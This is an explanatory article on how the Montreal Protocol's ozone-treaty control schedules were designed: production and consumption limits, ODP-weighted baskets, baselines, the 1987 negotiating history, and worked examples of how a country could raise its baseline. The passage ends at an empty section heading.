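# How the Montreal Protocol's control schedules were designed: baselines, weighted baskets, production transfers and supply allowances

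## What do the ozone treaty's control schedules limit?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty under which 197 countries and the European Union limit, and in most cases phase out, manufactured chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each of its control schedules covers one family of chemicals and sets ceilings, by date, on how much of that family a country may produce and how much it may consume. Most ceilings are percentages of what the country produced or consumed in an earlier reference period. In the treaty, "consume" means something closer to "add to the domestic supply" than to "use up".

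The treaty first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. Manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and used them to blow foam and to clean metal and electronic parts. Halons went into fire-extinguishing systems for large computer installations, military hardware and aircraft engines. Both are very stable, which made them useful but also harmful. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that the gases barely react in the lower atmosphere and hardly dissolve in rain, so they accumulate until air currents carry them up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them down, and their chlorine and bromine enter reactions that destroy ozone. These reactions are catalytic, meaning the chlorine or bromine atom emerges intact and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Atom for atom, bromine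 is about 60 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone. Stratospheric ozone matters because it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise reach the surface and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

No country can protect the ozone above its own territory by acting alone, because winds spread ozone-depleting gases around the globe. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years and CFC-12 one of about 102 years, where "lifetime" means the time in which some 63% of a gas disappears. If a country responsible for a tenth of world emissions stopped emitting completely while everyone else's emissions grew by 3% a year, world emissions would return to their old level in under four years. NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* assumes that growth rate for a world without the treaty.

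### The treaty and its two classes of parties

Governments first agreed on a treaty that set no numerical limits. The Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) shows that the duties were loose. The parties had to take "appropriate measures", cooperate in research and harmonise their policies, each according to its means and capabilities. The Convention also set out a procedure for adopting more specific agreements, called protocols, and for changing them. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989.

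The Protocol sorts its parties into two classes. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty, sets out the test in *Article 5*. A party falls under Article 5 if it is a developing country whose yearly consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted for ozone damage, was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the Protocol took effect for it, or at any later time up to 1 January 1999. All other parties are non-Article 5 parties.

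An Article 5 party may meet the limits on the older chemicals ten years late. During the delay, it must stay within 0.3 kilograms per person, which is also the threshold for Article 5 status. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* includes both the threshold and the ten-year delay in the text governments signed in 1987. For chemicals controlled later, such as the HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons, less ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs), the parties negotiated separate dates for Article 5 countries instead of applying a uniform ten-year delay.

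### The annexes

The treaty limits only the chemicals on its lists. In 1987 there was one list, Annex A, with eight chemicals. There are now five, and the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) divides them into groups as follows.

| Annex | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five CFCs, including CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Three halons | |
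| B | Ten other CFCs | Carbon tetrachloride | Methyl chloroform |
| C | HCFCs | Hydrobromofluorocarbons | Bromochloromethane |
| E | Methyl bromide | | |
| F | Seventeen HFCs | HFC-23 | |

Annex D lists products such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. It sets no production or consumption limits and is used for a separate rule, under which parties ban imports of those products from states outside the treaty.

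The limits generally apply to groups of chemicals within the annexes. Each group is a basket. A party adds up the chemicals in it and compares the total with one limit, and a saving in one basket does not count towards another. The HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons) are a partial exception because their production and consumption limits cover Annex F as a whole. They are also the only family on the lists that does not damage ozone. They warm the climate, and they replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. The parties added them to the treaty through an agreement reached in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

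The control schedules limit only the substances listed in the treaty's annexes. Dichloromethane, a short-lived chlorine compound, is not listed, and NOAA reports that its atmospheric concentration has risen substantially in recent years.

### What a party counts

The units of account come from two short provisions. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, the treaty's definitions, the two basic quantities are:

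production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

A party can deduct chemicals it destroys only if it uses a technology that the parties have approved. The parties are still adding to the approved list, and included a steam plasma arc process at their November 2026 meeting, the Ozone Secretariat reported. A party can also deduct feedstock, meaning a controlled chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another chemical, as when HCFC-22 becomes the plastic PTFE. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* in its 1987 wording included the deduction for destruction but not the one for feedstock, which the parties added later. Chemicals that a firm recovers from old equipment and reuses do not count as production.

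Parties weight their tonnes of each chemical by how much harm it does, because a tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another. For ozone-depleting chemicals, the weight is the ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a chemical destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, a party multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the ODP in the annex and adds the results within each group. The sum is the party's calculated level for that group, in ODP-tonnes. For HFCs, whose ODP is zero, the party multiplies by global warming potential instead, and the result is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

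Take an imaginary party that makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) in one year. It destroys 200 tonnes of the CFC-12 by an approved method, and its factories use 1,000 tonnes of the CFC-113 as feedstock. Its calculated level of production for the group is

(9,800 × 1.0) + (4,000 × 0.8) = 13,000 ODP-tonnes.

If the party also imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 4,000 tonnes of CFC-12 to other parties (both substances have an ODP of 1.0), its calculated level of consumption is 13,000 + 1,000 − 4,000 = 10,000 ODP-tonnes. It must keep the 13,000 under its production limit and the 10,000 under its consumption limit. Since 1993, parties have not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty.

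The schedules set limits as percentages of a baseline. For the original CFCs, a non-Article 5 party's baseline is its own calculated level of production or consumption in 1986, so a ceiling of 25% limits it to a quarter of that level. Article 5 parties use averages over later years.

The control period is the time over which a party totals its figures before comparing them with the limit. It is normally twelve months, but it has not always matched the calendar year. In the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a consolidated text that includes later changes, the CFC periods at first run from July to June. The parties moved to calendar years through one long period, from 1 July 1991 to 31 December 1992, with a limit of 150% of the 1986 level. Because this period lasted eighteen months, the permitted annual rate did not change.

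### Supply limits and emission limits

Nearly all the Protocol's limits apply to production and consumption, which are measures of supply. Ozone depletion depends on what escapes into the air, and the preamble says the parties are determined "to control equitably total global emissions". But a party can comply in full while its emissions stay high, and even a sharp cut in leaks does not increase the amount it may produce or consume.

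The treaty defines a controlled substance as a listed chemical, alone or in a mixture, but excludes a chemical inside a manufactured product unless the product is merely a container for transport or storage. A cylinder of CFC-12 that crosses a border therefore counts as an import of CFC-12, while a refrigerator with CFC-12 in its cooling circuit does not. If a factory fills refrigerators with CFC-12 and exports them, the chemical counts toward the exporting country's consumption, although the gas will probably leak out in the importing country.

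The treaty can count a chemical as consumed decades before it is emitted. CFC-12 that a factory sealed into a refrigerator in 1990 counted towards that year's consumption. If the refrigerator rusts in a dump and the gas escapes in 2010, the release isn't counted. Specialists call the chemicals held in existing equipment, foams and stockpiles "banks", and the production and consumption limits don't apply to them. The limit on new halon supply in non-Article 5 parties has been zero since 1994, apart from essential uses and supplies for Article 5 parties. NOAA still found 19% more halon-1301 in the air in 2020 than in 1999, because old systems continue to release small amounts and the gas lasts for decades.

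The schedules also do not limit production for feedstock, the chemicals that factories convert into other substances. The Protocol deducts feedstock from production because a chemical that is entirely converted should never reach the atmosphere, but some of it leaks along the way. Parties must report how much they make for feedstock, but the Protocol does not limit the leaks. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, has a further exclusion for the quantities that exporters and port authorities use to keep pests out of traded goods.

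The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for that agreement's tenth anniversary, argues that limiting supply suited HFCs better than the emission controls of the UN climate treaties, since substitutes already existed for many uses. HFC-23, the one case where the Protocol counts emissions, gives that view some support. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, so a limit on deliberate production would miss most of it. The parties therefore have to account for what each plant emits through leaks, vents and destruction devices. In November 2026 they were still discussing why the emissions countries report do not match what scientists observe in the atmosphere. Supply accounts can fail in a similar way, though, and NOAA counts unreported emissions of CFC-11 among the minor reasons ozone-depleting gases have declined more slowly than scientists projected in 2007.

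### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can change the schedules in two ways, which differ in whom they bind. An adjustment changes the terms for chemicals already on the lists. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, paragraph 9, the parties may use one to cut production or consumption further, change the dates, or revise the ODPs and global warming potentials. The Secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided it includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting, so neither group can outvote the other. The decision binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it. Unless the parties decide otherwise, it takes effect six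 months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, circulates it.

In practice, adjustments become binding soon after they are adopted. Parties meeting in Vienna adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and these became binding eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Adding a chemical to an annex requires an amendment, which changes the treaty itself. The voting threshold is lower, since two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment without separate majorities in each class. But an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, and by default it enters into force only after two-thirds of all parties have done so, which would mean 132 with today's membership. The parties instead required only twenty ratifications for the 1997 amendment, according to the depositary's notice that the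 University of Oregon (1997) reproduces, and did the same for the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

There have been five amendments, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016. The latest, the Kigali Amendment, entered into force on 1 January 2019. By October 2026, ten years after its adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it. Its HFC limits do not bind the other 23. Those countries still have a reason to ratify, because the Protocol's trade bans treat a country that has not accepted the controls on a given chemical as a non-party for that chemical.

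### Five design choices

How tightly a schedule limits parties depends on five choices the negotiators made. They capped both production and consumption, so that exporting and importing countries each have a ceiling. They measured most cuts from each party's own past supply, which gave heavy users more room than light ones. They weighted chemicals by the damage each tonne does, but let parties trade one chemical off against another only within a group. They usually began with a freeze and followed it with cuts on fixed dates, with later dates for Article 5 parties. They also let parties transfer production rights to each other and, for a time, let producers exceed their limits to supply Article 5 parties.

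## Why does the treaty limit both production and consumption?

If every country had joined the treaty at once and made the same percentage cuts, a limit on production and a limit on consumption would have allowed the same world total. A country's consumption is counted as its production plus imports minus exports, so trade cancels out across all countries and world consumption equals world production. The choice of limit mainly affects which countries get the chemicals. Negotiators argued about it from December 1986 until their final session in September 1987, and finally adopted both.

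### Two ways to count

Before the negotiations began, the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of today's European Union, already disagreed about what to limit. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the United States then wanted international controls on particular uses, starting with aerosols, while the EC preferred to limit the capacity of CFC factories. In September 1986 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which organised the talks, held a workshop in Virginia to compare such strategies. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) records that one speaker had modelled production limits as well as limits on aerosols and foams, and found neither strict enough to limit the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere.

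Formal negotiations opened in Geneva that December, and by then both sides were proposing limits on national totals. The European Community (EC) wanted to limit production. Its *Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1986) argued that CFCs that were never made could not escape, and that governments could easily enforce a production limit. It argued that direct controls on emissions would take too long to set up, because there were very many sources and they leaked at different rates. It considered quotas on use attractive, but they needed detailed trade data that did not exist.

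The European Commission added two economic arguments at the April 1987 session, recorded in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). It said that restricting supply would give every user a market incentive to switch to substitutes, and that the market would allocate the remaining CFCs more efficiently than officials could.

The United States wanted to count trade as well. Its draft treaty text, issued as UNEP's *Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986), used a quantity that delegates came to call "adjusted production":

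adjusted production = production + bulk imports − bulk exports to other parties − amount destroyed

"Bulk" leaves out chemicals inside finished products. The result is nearly what the treaty now calls consumption, a name one expert suggested during the February 1987 session. In a letter that UNEP (1987) circulated at that session, the United States argued that the formula would let parties trade freely with each other and would divide supply more fairly than a production limit. It would also give some responsibility to countries that used CFCs but did not make them. As for the missing data, each party would have to report only four totals a year, and most countries could already obtain all of them except the amount destroyed.

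Most governments that took a position leaned towards the American approach. Sweden said in December that every country using CFCs had to take responsibility for the damage, and Switzerland supported adjusted production in April. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) shows that most of the experts who addressed the question at the February session favoured counting either emissions or adjusted production. The Commission replied that adjusted production was too complicated to implement effectively. But it would have been simple for many countries. One developing country's delegate pointed out that every term in the formula except imports was zero for that country.

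### What each side stood to gain

The EC was a large exporter of CFCs. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives the EC's 1986 figures for the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. EC factories made 371,795 tonnes and exported 111,449 tonnes, or about 30%. Users within the EC took 259,250 tonnes. More than half of that, 136,248 tonnes, went into aerosols, for which manufacturers already had alternatives.

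If the treaty had halved production without limiting consumption, the EC could still have made about 185,900 tonnes. If it had then stopped exporting, it would have had to cut its own use by only 28%, or about 73,400 tonnes. It could have done that by giving up a little over half of its CFC aerosols, without cutting use in refrigeration, foam or solvents. Its foreign customers would have lost their whole supply from Europe.

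Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated the control article, describes the same danger in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. He recalls that a limit on production alone would have given the Europeans control of the world market, because they could meet their own needs by exporting less. Reinstein puts the exported share at about 40%, which is higher than McDonald's figures, but the argument also holds at 30%.

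DuPont, the largest US producer, announced in October 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The British company ICI did not have substitutes yet, and Reinstein describes the talks as partly a trade negotiation on behalf of companies that were ahead or behind in developing them. These commercial interests explain why the United States wanted deep cuts better than they explain the choice of formula. But the formula also mattered commercially, because a limit on consumption alone would have left American plants that lost sales at home free to produce for export and compete for Europe's customers.

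Importing countries had the most to fear from a production limit. One expert warned in February that small countries could face higher costs or shortages if producers kept CFCs for their own users. In December, another delegate had warned that a freeze at 1986 production would give current producers a monopoly, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). A country that made no CFCs in 1986 would have had a limit of zero. The EC's model treaty articles, issued as UNEP's *Provisional Proposal by the European Community* (1987), partly addressed this problem. They would have allowed a developing country without factories to start production, up to the amount it had consumed in 1986.

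Colombia's delegate complained in April that the differences over production, imports and consumption seemed to reflect economic motives, when fairness should have been the test. That was a reasonable reading of both sides. The EC was right that a CFC's effect on the stratosphere doesn't depend on which country it comes from, but for the same reason its environmental argument couldn't settle who should get the remaining supply.

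### One exporter under three rules

Take a country that makes 100 units of CFCs in the baseline year, imports 5 and exports 40. Its consumption is

100 + 5 − 40 = 65 units.

The treaty now requires a 50% cut. The table shows what the country may do under each kind of limit if it keeps importing 5 units.

| The 50% cut applies to | Most it may make | Most it may keep at home | What happens to exports |
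|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | 50 | No limit; 55 if it exports nothing | Can fall from 40 to zero |
| Consumption only | No limit | 32.5 | Can rise to 72.5 if it still makes 100 |
| Both | 50 | 32.5 | At least 22.5 if it makes the full 50 |

If only production is cut, the country can protect its own users by ending exports. Home supply then falls by about 15%, from 65 to 55, while foreign customers get nothing. A government might not order this, and the market might not produce it, since foreign customers could outbid domestic ones. But a limit on production alone would not protect foreign customers if it happened.

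If the treaty cut only consumption, the effect on production would depend on who buys the country's exports. Customers that are parties facing the same cut, and that buy only from this country, may take 20 units instead of 40. If the country's own imports also halve, to 2.5 units, it has a reason to make only 32.5 + 20 − 2.5 = 50 units, the same as under a production limit. Customers outside the treaty face no such limit. If they want 72.5 units, the factory can keep making 100, and world production does not fall.

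Each limit restricts what the other would allow. The country can't make more than 50 units, however many buyers it finds abroad, and it can't use all 50 at home. If it runs its factories up to the limit, it has at least 22.5 units that it may sell only abroad, slightly more than half of its old exports. The treaty does not oblige it to export, and it could make 27.5 units, import 5 and sell nothing abroad. But it would lose sales without gaining any supply for its own users.

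A 50% cut in both production and consumption from the EC's 1986 levels would have left about 129,600 tonnes for home use and about 56,300 tonnes that EC factories could make only for export. The EC could still have met the whole consumption cut by giving up CFC aerosols. The United States had already made most of that easy reduction in 1978.

### From the April formula to the treaty

In December 1986 the EC proposed limits on production only. By February 1987 it had accepted an import freeze for countries that made no CFCs, and by April it was considering limits on both production and imports for every country. The Commission's delegate warned that month that the EC would have extreme difficulty moving any further towards consumption control.

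Reinstein's account of what happened next is one participant's memory. In it, Reinstein and a friend in the Commission, who had both negotiated steel agreements in the early 1980s, went to dinner in Geneva, drank too much beer and concluded that the only way out was to control both production and consumption. Their instructions prevented either of them from proposing this, so they asked Sweden's delegate to do it, and both then promised to take the idea home as if it were new to them. The official record partly supports this account. UNEP reports that a working group in April built a revised formula on proposals from Sweden and the EC, and that the formula "enjoyed wide acceptance".

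Under the April formula, each party would first freeze its production and, separately, its imports at 1986 levels. Some years later, it would reduce production and consumption to percentages still to be agreed, with 1990 in brackets as an alternative base year for consumption. Negotiators put off deciding how to count finished products and exports to non-parties.

The July draft, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), kept this structure and added deadlines and percentages. The freeze on production and imports would begin within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Production and consumption would each fall to 80% of 1986 levels within four years, and to 50% within eight or ten years.

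The first phase still had the weakness of a production limit, because it did not count exports. The country in the example could have kept making 100 units and importing 5, stopped exporting, and raised its home supply from 65 to 105 during the freeze. An import freeze would also have prevented a country from closing a factory and buying the same amount abroad. The treaty governments signed in September avoids both problems by limiting consumption from the start. According to McDonald's summary, parties froze production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, and were to reduce both to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The production limit was slightly looser, mainly so that producers could supply developing countries.

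Drafters also had to decide whether and where to subtract destroyed chemicals. In February one expert called the deduction misleading because no technology for destroying used CFCs seemed to exist. Another answered that credit for destruction would encourage someone to develop the technology. The April formula subtracted destroyed amounts separately from production and from consumption. The July draft put the deduction in the definition of production, so it carried over to consumption automatically, and the treaty kept that arrangement.

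The last opposition to the compromise came from within the US government. Reinstein recalls that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a harder line against the EC and opposed the compromise when the final session began in Montreal. Reinstein, who chaired the committee that coordinated the US agencies, overrode the agency's objections that week.

### Exports to non-parties

When one party sells to another, the exporter subtracts the sale in calculating its consumption and the importer adds it. If the buyer is outside the treaty, the exporter subtracts the sale but no party adds it. The American draft of 1986 therefore allowed parties to subtract only exports to other parties. The July 1987 draft let them subtract all exports. The final text let them subtract all exports until the end of 1992, but only exports to other parties from 1 January 1993.

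Suppose 10 of the example country's 40 exported units go to a non-party. Until the end of 1992 its consumption is still 65. Under the new rule the same trade gives

100 + 5 − 30 = 75 units.

Its baseline stays at 65, so a cut to 80% limits it to 52. If it keeps selling 10 units to the non-party, it can keep only 42 for its own users. Unlike sales to parties, each unit sold outside the treaty now reduces the amount it can keep for domestic use by one unit.

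The OECD says the rule was meant to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. Importing countries also had their own reasons to join. A country that stayed outside could expect its suppliers to charge more or stop selling, and it could solve this by ratifying. The ten-year delay for Article 5 parties also meant that joining put little burden on many developing countries at first. Negotiators announced the rule more than five years before it took effect, which gave importers time to act.

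The original treaty went further for Article 5 parties by banning their exports to non-parties. An accounting penalty would have had little effect on them, since the percentage limits did not yet apply to them. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 extended the export ban to all parties that ratified them. For CFCs and halons, this wider ban began in January 1993, on the same day as the accounting rule, and largely replaced it. But in 1997 only 116 of the Protocol's 163 parties had ratified the London amendment. For any of the others that weren't Article 5 parties, the accounting rule was still the main restraint on exports to non-parties.

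It is unclear how many countries joined because of the rule. McDonald reported in 1989 that China and India were thought to be waiting to see what assistance they would get, and the parties later added $80 million to the treaty's fund for the two countries' accession. Money probably mattered more to them than the threat to their imports. Reinstein says the American negotiators were thinking of industrialising countries such as South Korea, which might otherwise have stayed outside the treaty and sold cheaper refrigerators made with CFCs. Bans on imports from non-parties addressed that threat more directly than the accounting rule did.

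### Weak points in the accounts

The EC's concern about paperwork was reasonable, because a government can check a production limit at the factories, but for a consumption limit it also needs reliable figures from its ports. Six months after the signing, experts met in Nairobi to harmonise countries' data on production, imports and exports, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988).

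Total consumption is also accurate only if importing countries record the same shipments that exporting countries report. If one party reports an export of 10 units and the buyer's customs office misses it, those 10 units are missing from the total. Smuggling has the same effect. By 1997 illegal trade in CFCs had become serious enough for the parties to agree to require licences for all imports and exports. The production limit helps because the 10 units still count against the producer's ceiling wherever they go.

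The formula in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* leaves out stocks, so a country can move supply from one year to the next. Suppose the example country may consume 65 units this year and 32.5 next year. If it uses 55 this year and stores 10, its users can have 42.5 next year, while its reported consumption is 32.5. Total supply over the two years stays within the combined limits, so the harm is limited. But users feel the cut later than the schedule implies, and a country that needs less than its limit has a reason to acquire the full amount anyway.

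Exports from stock can even make consumption negative. A country that makes and imports nothing but exports 10 stored units to another party has a consumption of

0 + 0 − 10 = −10 units.

The negative figure corrects an earlier entry, because the country counted the 10 units as its own consumption in the year it acquired them. It does not mean that any CFCs were removed from the world. The total over several years is correct, but the treaty's limits apply to each control period separately. With a limit of 32.5, the country could make 37.5 units and import 5 for its own users, export the 10 stored units, and report consumption of 32.5 although 42.5 had reached its home market. It would then be carrying unused room under its consumption limit from an earlier, looser year into a stricter one. It cannot expand its production limit this way, because exports from stock do not enter the production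 figure.

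## How were the baselines chosen, and could a country gain from a high one?

A higher baseline gives a country extra room every year until its limit reaches zero, while carrying stock from one year into the next gives it extra room only once. If a country must halve its consumption, it may consume 50 units with a baseline of 100, or 60 with a baseline of 120. Governments therefore had good reason to care which years the treaty used and what their own figures for those years were.

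A country's baseline for a chemical may not come from the base year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005) uses "base year" for the first year on which parties must report data for a chemical, and "baseline" for the quantity to which the control schedule's percentages apply. For CFCs, the base year is 1986 for all parties, but only industrial countries take their baseline from that year.

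### The formulas

The table follows the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

| Substances | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons (Annex A) | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform (Annex B) | 1989 | Average of 1998–2000 |
| Methyl bromide | 1991 | Average of 1995–1998 |
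| HCFCs (consumption) | 1989 HCFCs + 2.8% of 1989 CFCs | Average of 2009–2010 |
| HFCs | Average of 2011–2013 + 15% of HCFC baseline | Group 1: average of 2020–2022 + 65% of HCFC baseline. Group 2: average of 2024–2026 + 65% of HCFC baseline |

Hydrobromofluorocarbons and bromochloromethane have no baseline, because the parties went straight to a ban.

Baselines for industrial countries always used years that had already ended. In September 1987 governments chose 1986, in 1990 they chose 1989 for the Annex B chemicals, and in 2016 they chose 2011 to 2013 for HFCs. Baselines for Article 5 parties mostly used years still to come. The treaty signed in 1987 set 1995 to 1997 as the baseline for their consumption of CFCs and halons, more than seven years ahead. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997) added the matching rule for production when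 those three years were nearly over.

Both rules include a ceiling. For Annex A chemicals, an Article 5 party must use its average or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. For Annex B the ceiling is 0.2 kilograms per person. A country of 20 million people therefore could not have a CFC baseline above 6,000 ODP-tonnes, however much it imported in the averaging years. Few countries came near the ceiling. The 104 Article 5 parties that had reported their 2025 data by August 2026 have CFC consumption baselines totalling 65,126 ODP-tonnes, or about 0.02 kilograms per present inhabitant. The figure would be higher using their smaller 1990s populations, but a typical country could still have raised its baseline several times over before reaching the ceiling.

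The HCFC baseline for industrial countries combines a country's 1989 HCFC consumption with a small share of its 1989 CFC consumption. The HCFC market was small in 1989, and manufacturers expected to use HCFCs in place of CFCs. A baseline of HCFC consumption alone would have blocked that switch, so the parties added the CFC share. Because HCFCs deplete so little ozone per tonne, even a small share allows a much larger tonnage of them. For every 100 ODP-tonnes of CFCs consumed in 1989, a country gets 2.8 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs, which is about 51 tonnes of HCFC-22 (ODP 0.055).

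The share was originally 3.1%. The parties cut it in 1995, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that consumed 1,000 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs in 1989, the baseline fell from

1,000 + 3,100 = 4,100 to 1,000 + 2,800 = 3,800 ODP-tonnes.

That is a 7% cut at every step of the schedule, although none of the schedule's percentages or dates changed. Countries that had used few CFCs lost almost nothing.

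An industrial country's HCFC production baseline is the average of two figures, one from applying the formula to its 1989 production and the other from applying it to its 1989 consumption. Averaging raises the baseline for net importers, lowers it for net exporters, and gives one even to countries with no factories. The Holy See, for example, has a consumption baseline of 0.2 ODP-tonnes and a production baseline of 0.1.

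The parties used the same method for HFCs in Kigali. A country that still relied on HCFCs would have had few HFCs to count in the averaging years, so each country adds part of its HCFC baseline, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan add 25%, while other industrial countries add 15%. An industrial country's HCFC baseline includes a share of its 1989 CFC consumption, so the CFCs it used that year still slightly increase the HFCs it may use today. The Holy See's production baseline also carried over, giving it an HFC production baseline of 407 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

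Group 2 consists of ten Article 5 parties: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their averaging years end on 31 December 2026, and their limits begin in 2028. All other Article 5 parties are in Group 1, whose limits began in 2024.

### A past year or a future one

A country cannot inflate a baseline set in a past year by importing more CFCs, which is the main argument for using one. The main argument against it is that it rewards whoever used the most. The United States has a CFC consumption baseline of 305,964 ODP-tonnes, or nearly 1.3 kilograms per person for its 1986 population of about 240 million. After a 50% cut, it could still have consumed about twice as much per person as the treaty allowed an Article 5 party. A past year also gives no credit for earlier restraint. The CFC aerosols that American firms had already given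 up added nothing to the US baseline, while the EC's counted in full towards its own.

Good figures for a past year may not exist. The July 1987 draft let parties send estimates for 1986 where they had no data. By October 1988, UNEP had figures or estimates from 66 countries and the EC, and it put world consumption in 1986 at roughly 1,149,000 tonnes. Countries that join late have a harder task. Eritrea ratified the treaty in March 2005 and then had to report data to the Ozone Secretariat for 1986, which was seven years before it became independent. In October 2005 the Secretariat still listed the figures as missing. Azerbaijan ratified the Kigali Amendment in November 2025, and in August 2026 it was three months late with its HFC data for 2011 to 2013.

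A future baseline year gives governments time to set up proper records and lets poorer countries grow before the limits apply. But countries also know in advance which years will count, so they could raise their baselines. Negotiators came close to accepting that risk for all countries. UNEP's July 1987 draft still included the April option of using 1990 as the baseline for consumption, in a footnote to the two main cuts.

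With 1990 as the base year, a large exporter could have secured a much higher consumption limit without making any more CFCs. Under the July draft's freeze, the exporting country in the previous section's example could have raised its consumption from 65 units to 105 by ending its exports. If it had done so in 1990, a cut to 80% of that level would have left it 84 units, more than the 65 it used in 1986. Even a 50% cut would have left it 52.5, only 19% below its 1986 level. The final treaty prevented this by using 1986 as the base year for both production and consumption.

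The Soviet Union objected to naming 1986 at all. Its five-year plan ran from 1986 to 1990 and included new CFC plants, so a 1986 baseline would have left it with factories it could not fully use. The negotiators kept 1986 and added a clause for plants already under way, Article 2, paragraph 6. A country outside Article 5 may add a new plant's output to its 1986 production if it meets four conditions:

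- the plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the treaty;
- national legislation provided for it before 1 January 1987;
- the country finished it by 31 December 1990;
- the extra output does not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

The clause does not name the Soviet Union, which had about 280 million people and could have consumed up to about 140,000 ODP-tonnes under the last condition. The first two conditions stopped other governments from announcing plants once they had seen the text. According to UNEP, experts who met in The Hague in October 1988 stressed that a country had to prove to the Secretariat that it met the conditions on dates. The clause still favoured a planned economy, because a company in a market economy that intended to expand by 1990 would rarely have had national legislation to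 cite.

### What one extra purchase could earn

Take a country of 10 million people that makes no CFCs, exports none and imports 900 ODP-tonnes a year. In 1997, the last of the averaging years, it imports 300 tonnes more than usual. Its baseline becomes

(900 + 900 + 1,200) ÷ 3 = 1,000 ODP-tonnes.

The purchase is legal, because the country's only limit in 1997 is 0.3 kilograms per person, or 3,000 tonnes in total. From July 1999 it must stay at or below its baseline. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1995 in Vienna at the Seventh Meeting* (1995), the later cuts are those agreed in London in 1990, with the usual ten-year delay. The table shows what the country gains from the extra 300 tonnes.

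| Period | Share of baseline allowed | Yearly limit without the purchase | Yearly limit with it | Extra over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 to 2004 | 100% | 900 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 2005 to 2006 | 50% | 450 | 500 | 100 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 15% | 135 | 150 | 45 |
| From 2010 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the country adds 300 tonnes to its consumption in 1997, it may consume 695 tonnes more between 1999 and 2009. Nearly four-fifths of this gain comes during the freeze, and the higher baseline gives no further gain once the limit reaches zero. The country can also store the 300 tonnes and use them later.

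Averaging reduces the gain: the same purchase would have added three times as much allowance if 1997 alone had been the baseline year. The ceiling can remove the gain altogether. With 3 million people instead of 10 million, the country could not have a baseline above 900 tonnes, and the purchase would have added nothing. The country also has to pay for the 300 tonnes, and the extra allowance is useful only if its users would otherwise run short.

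Importing more to raise the baseline gains a country more with HFCs than with CFCs, because HFC limits never reach zero. Suppose a Group 2 country imports 300 extra units in 2026, which raises its baseline by 100. It may then consume 100 more units a year from 2028, 90 more from 2032, 80 more from 2037 and 70 more from 2042. By the end of 2046 these add up to 1,600 units, more than twice the gain in the CFC case. From 2047 it may consume 15 extra units a year for as long as the treaty lasts.

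Group 2 governments have known since October 2016 which years would count toward their baselines. Parties have nine months to report a year's data, so the 2026 figures are due at the end of September 2027. The limits that depend on them begin three months later, which leaves little time to question a surprising figure.

### Inflation or ordinary growth?

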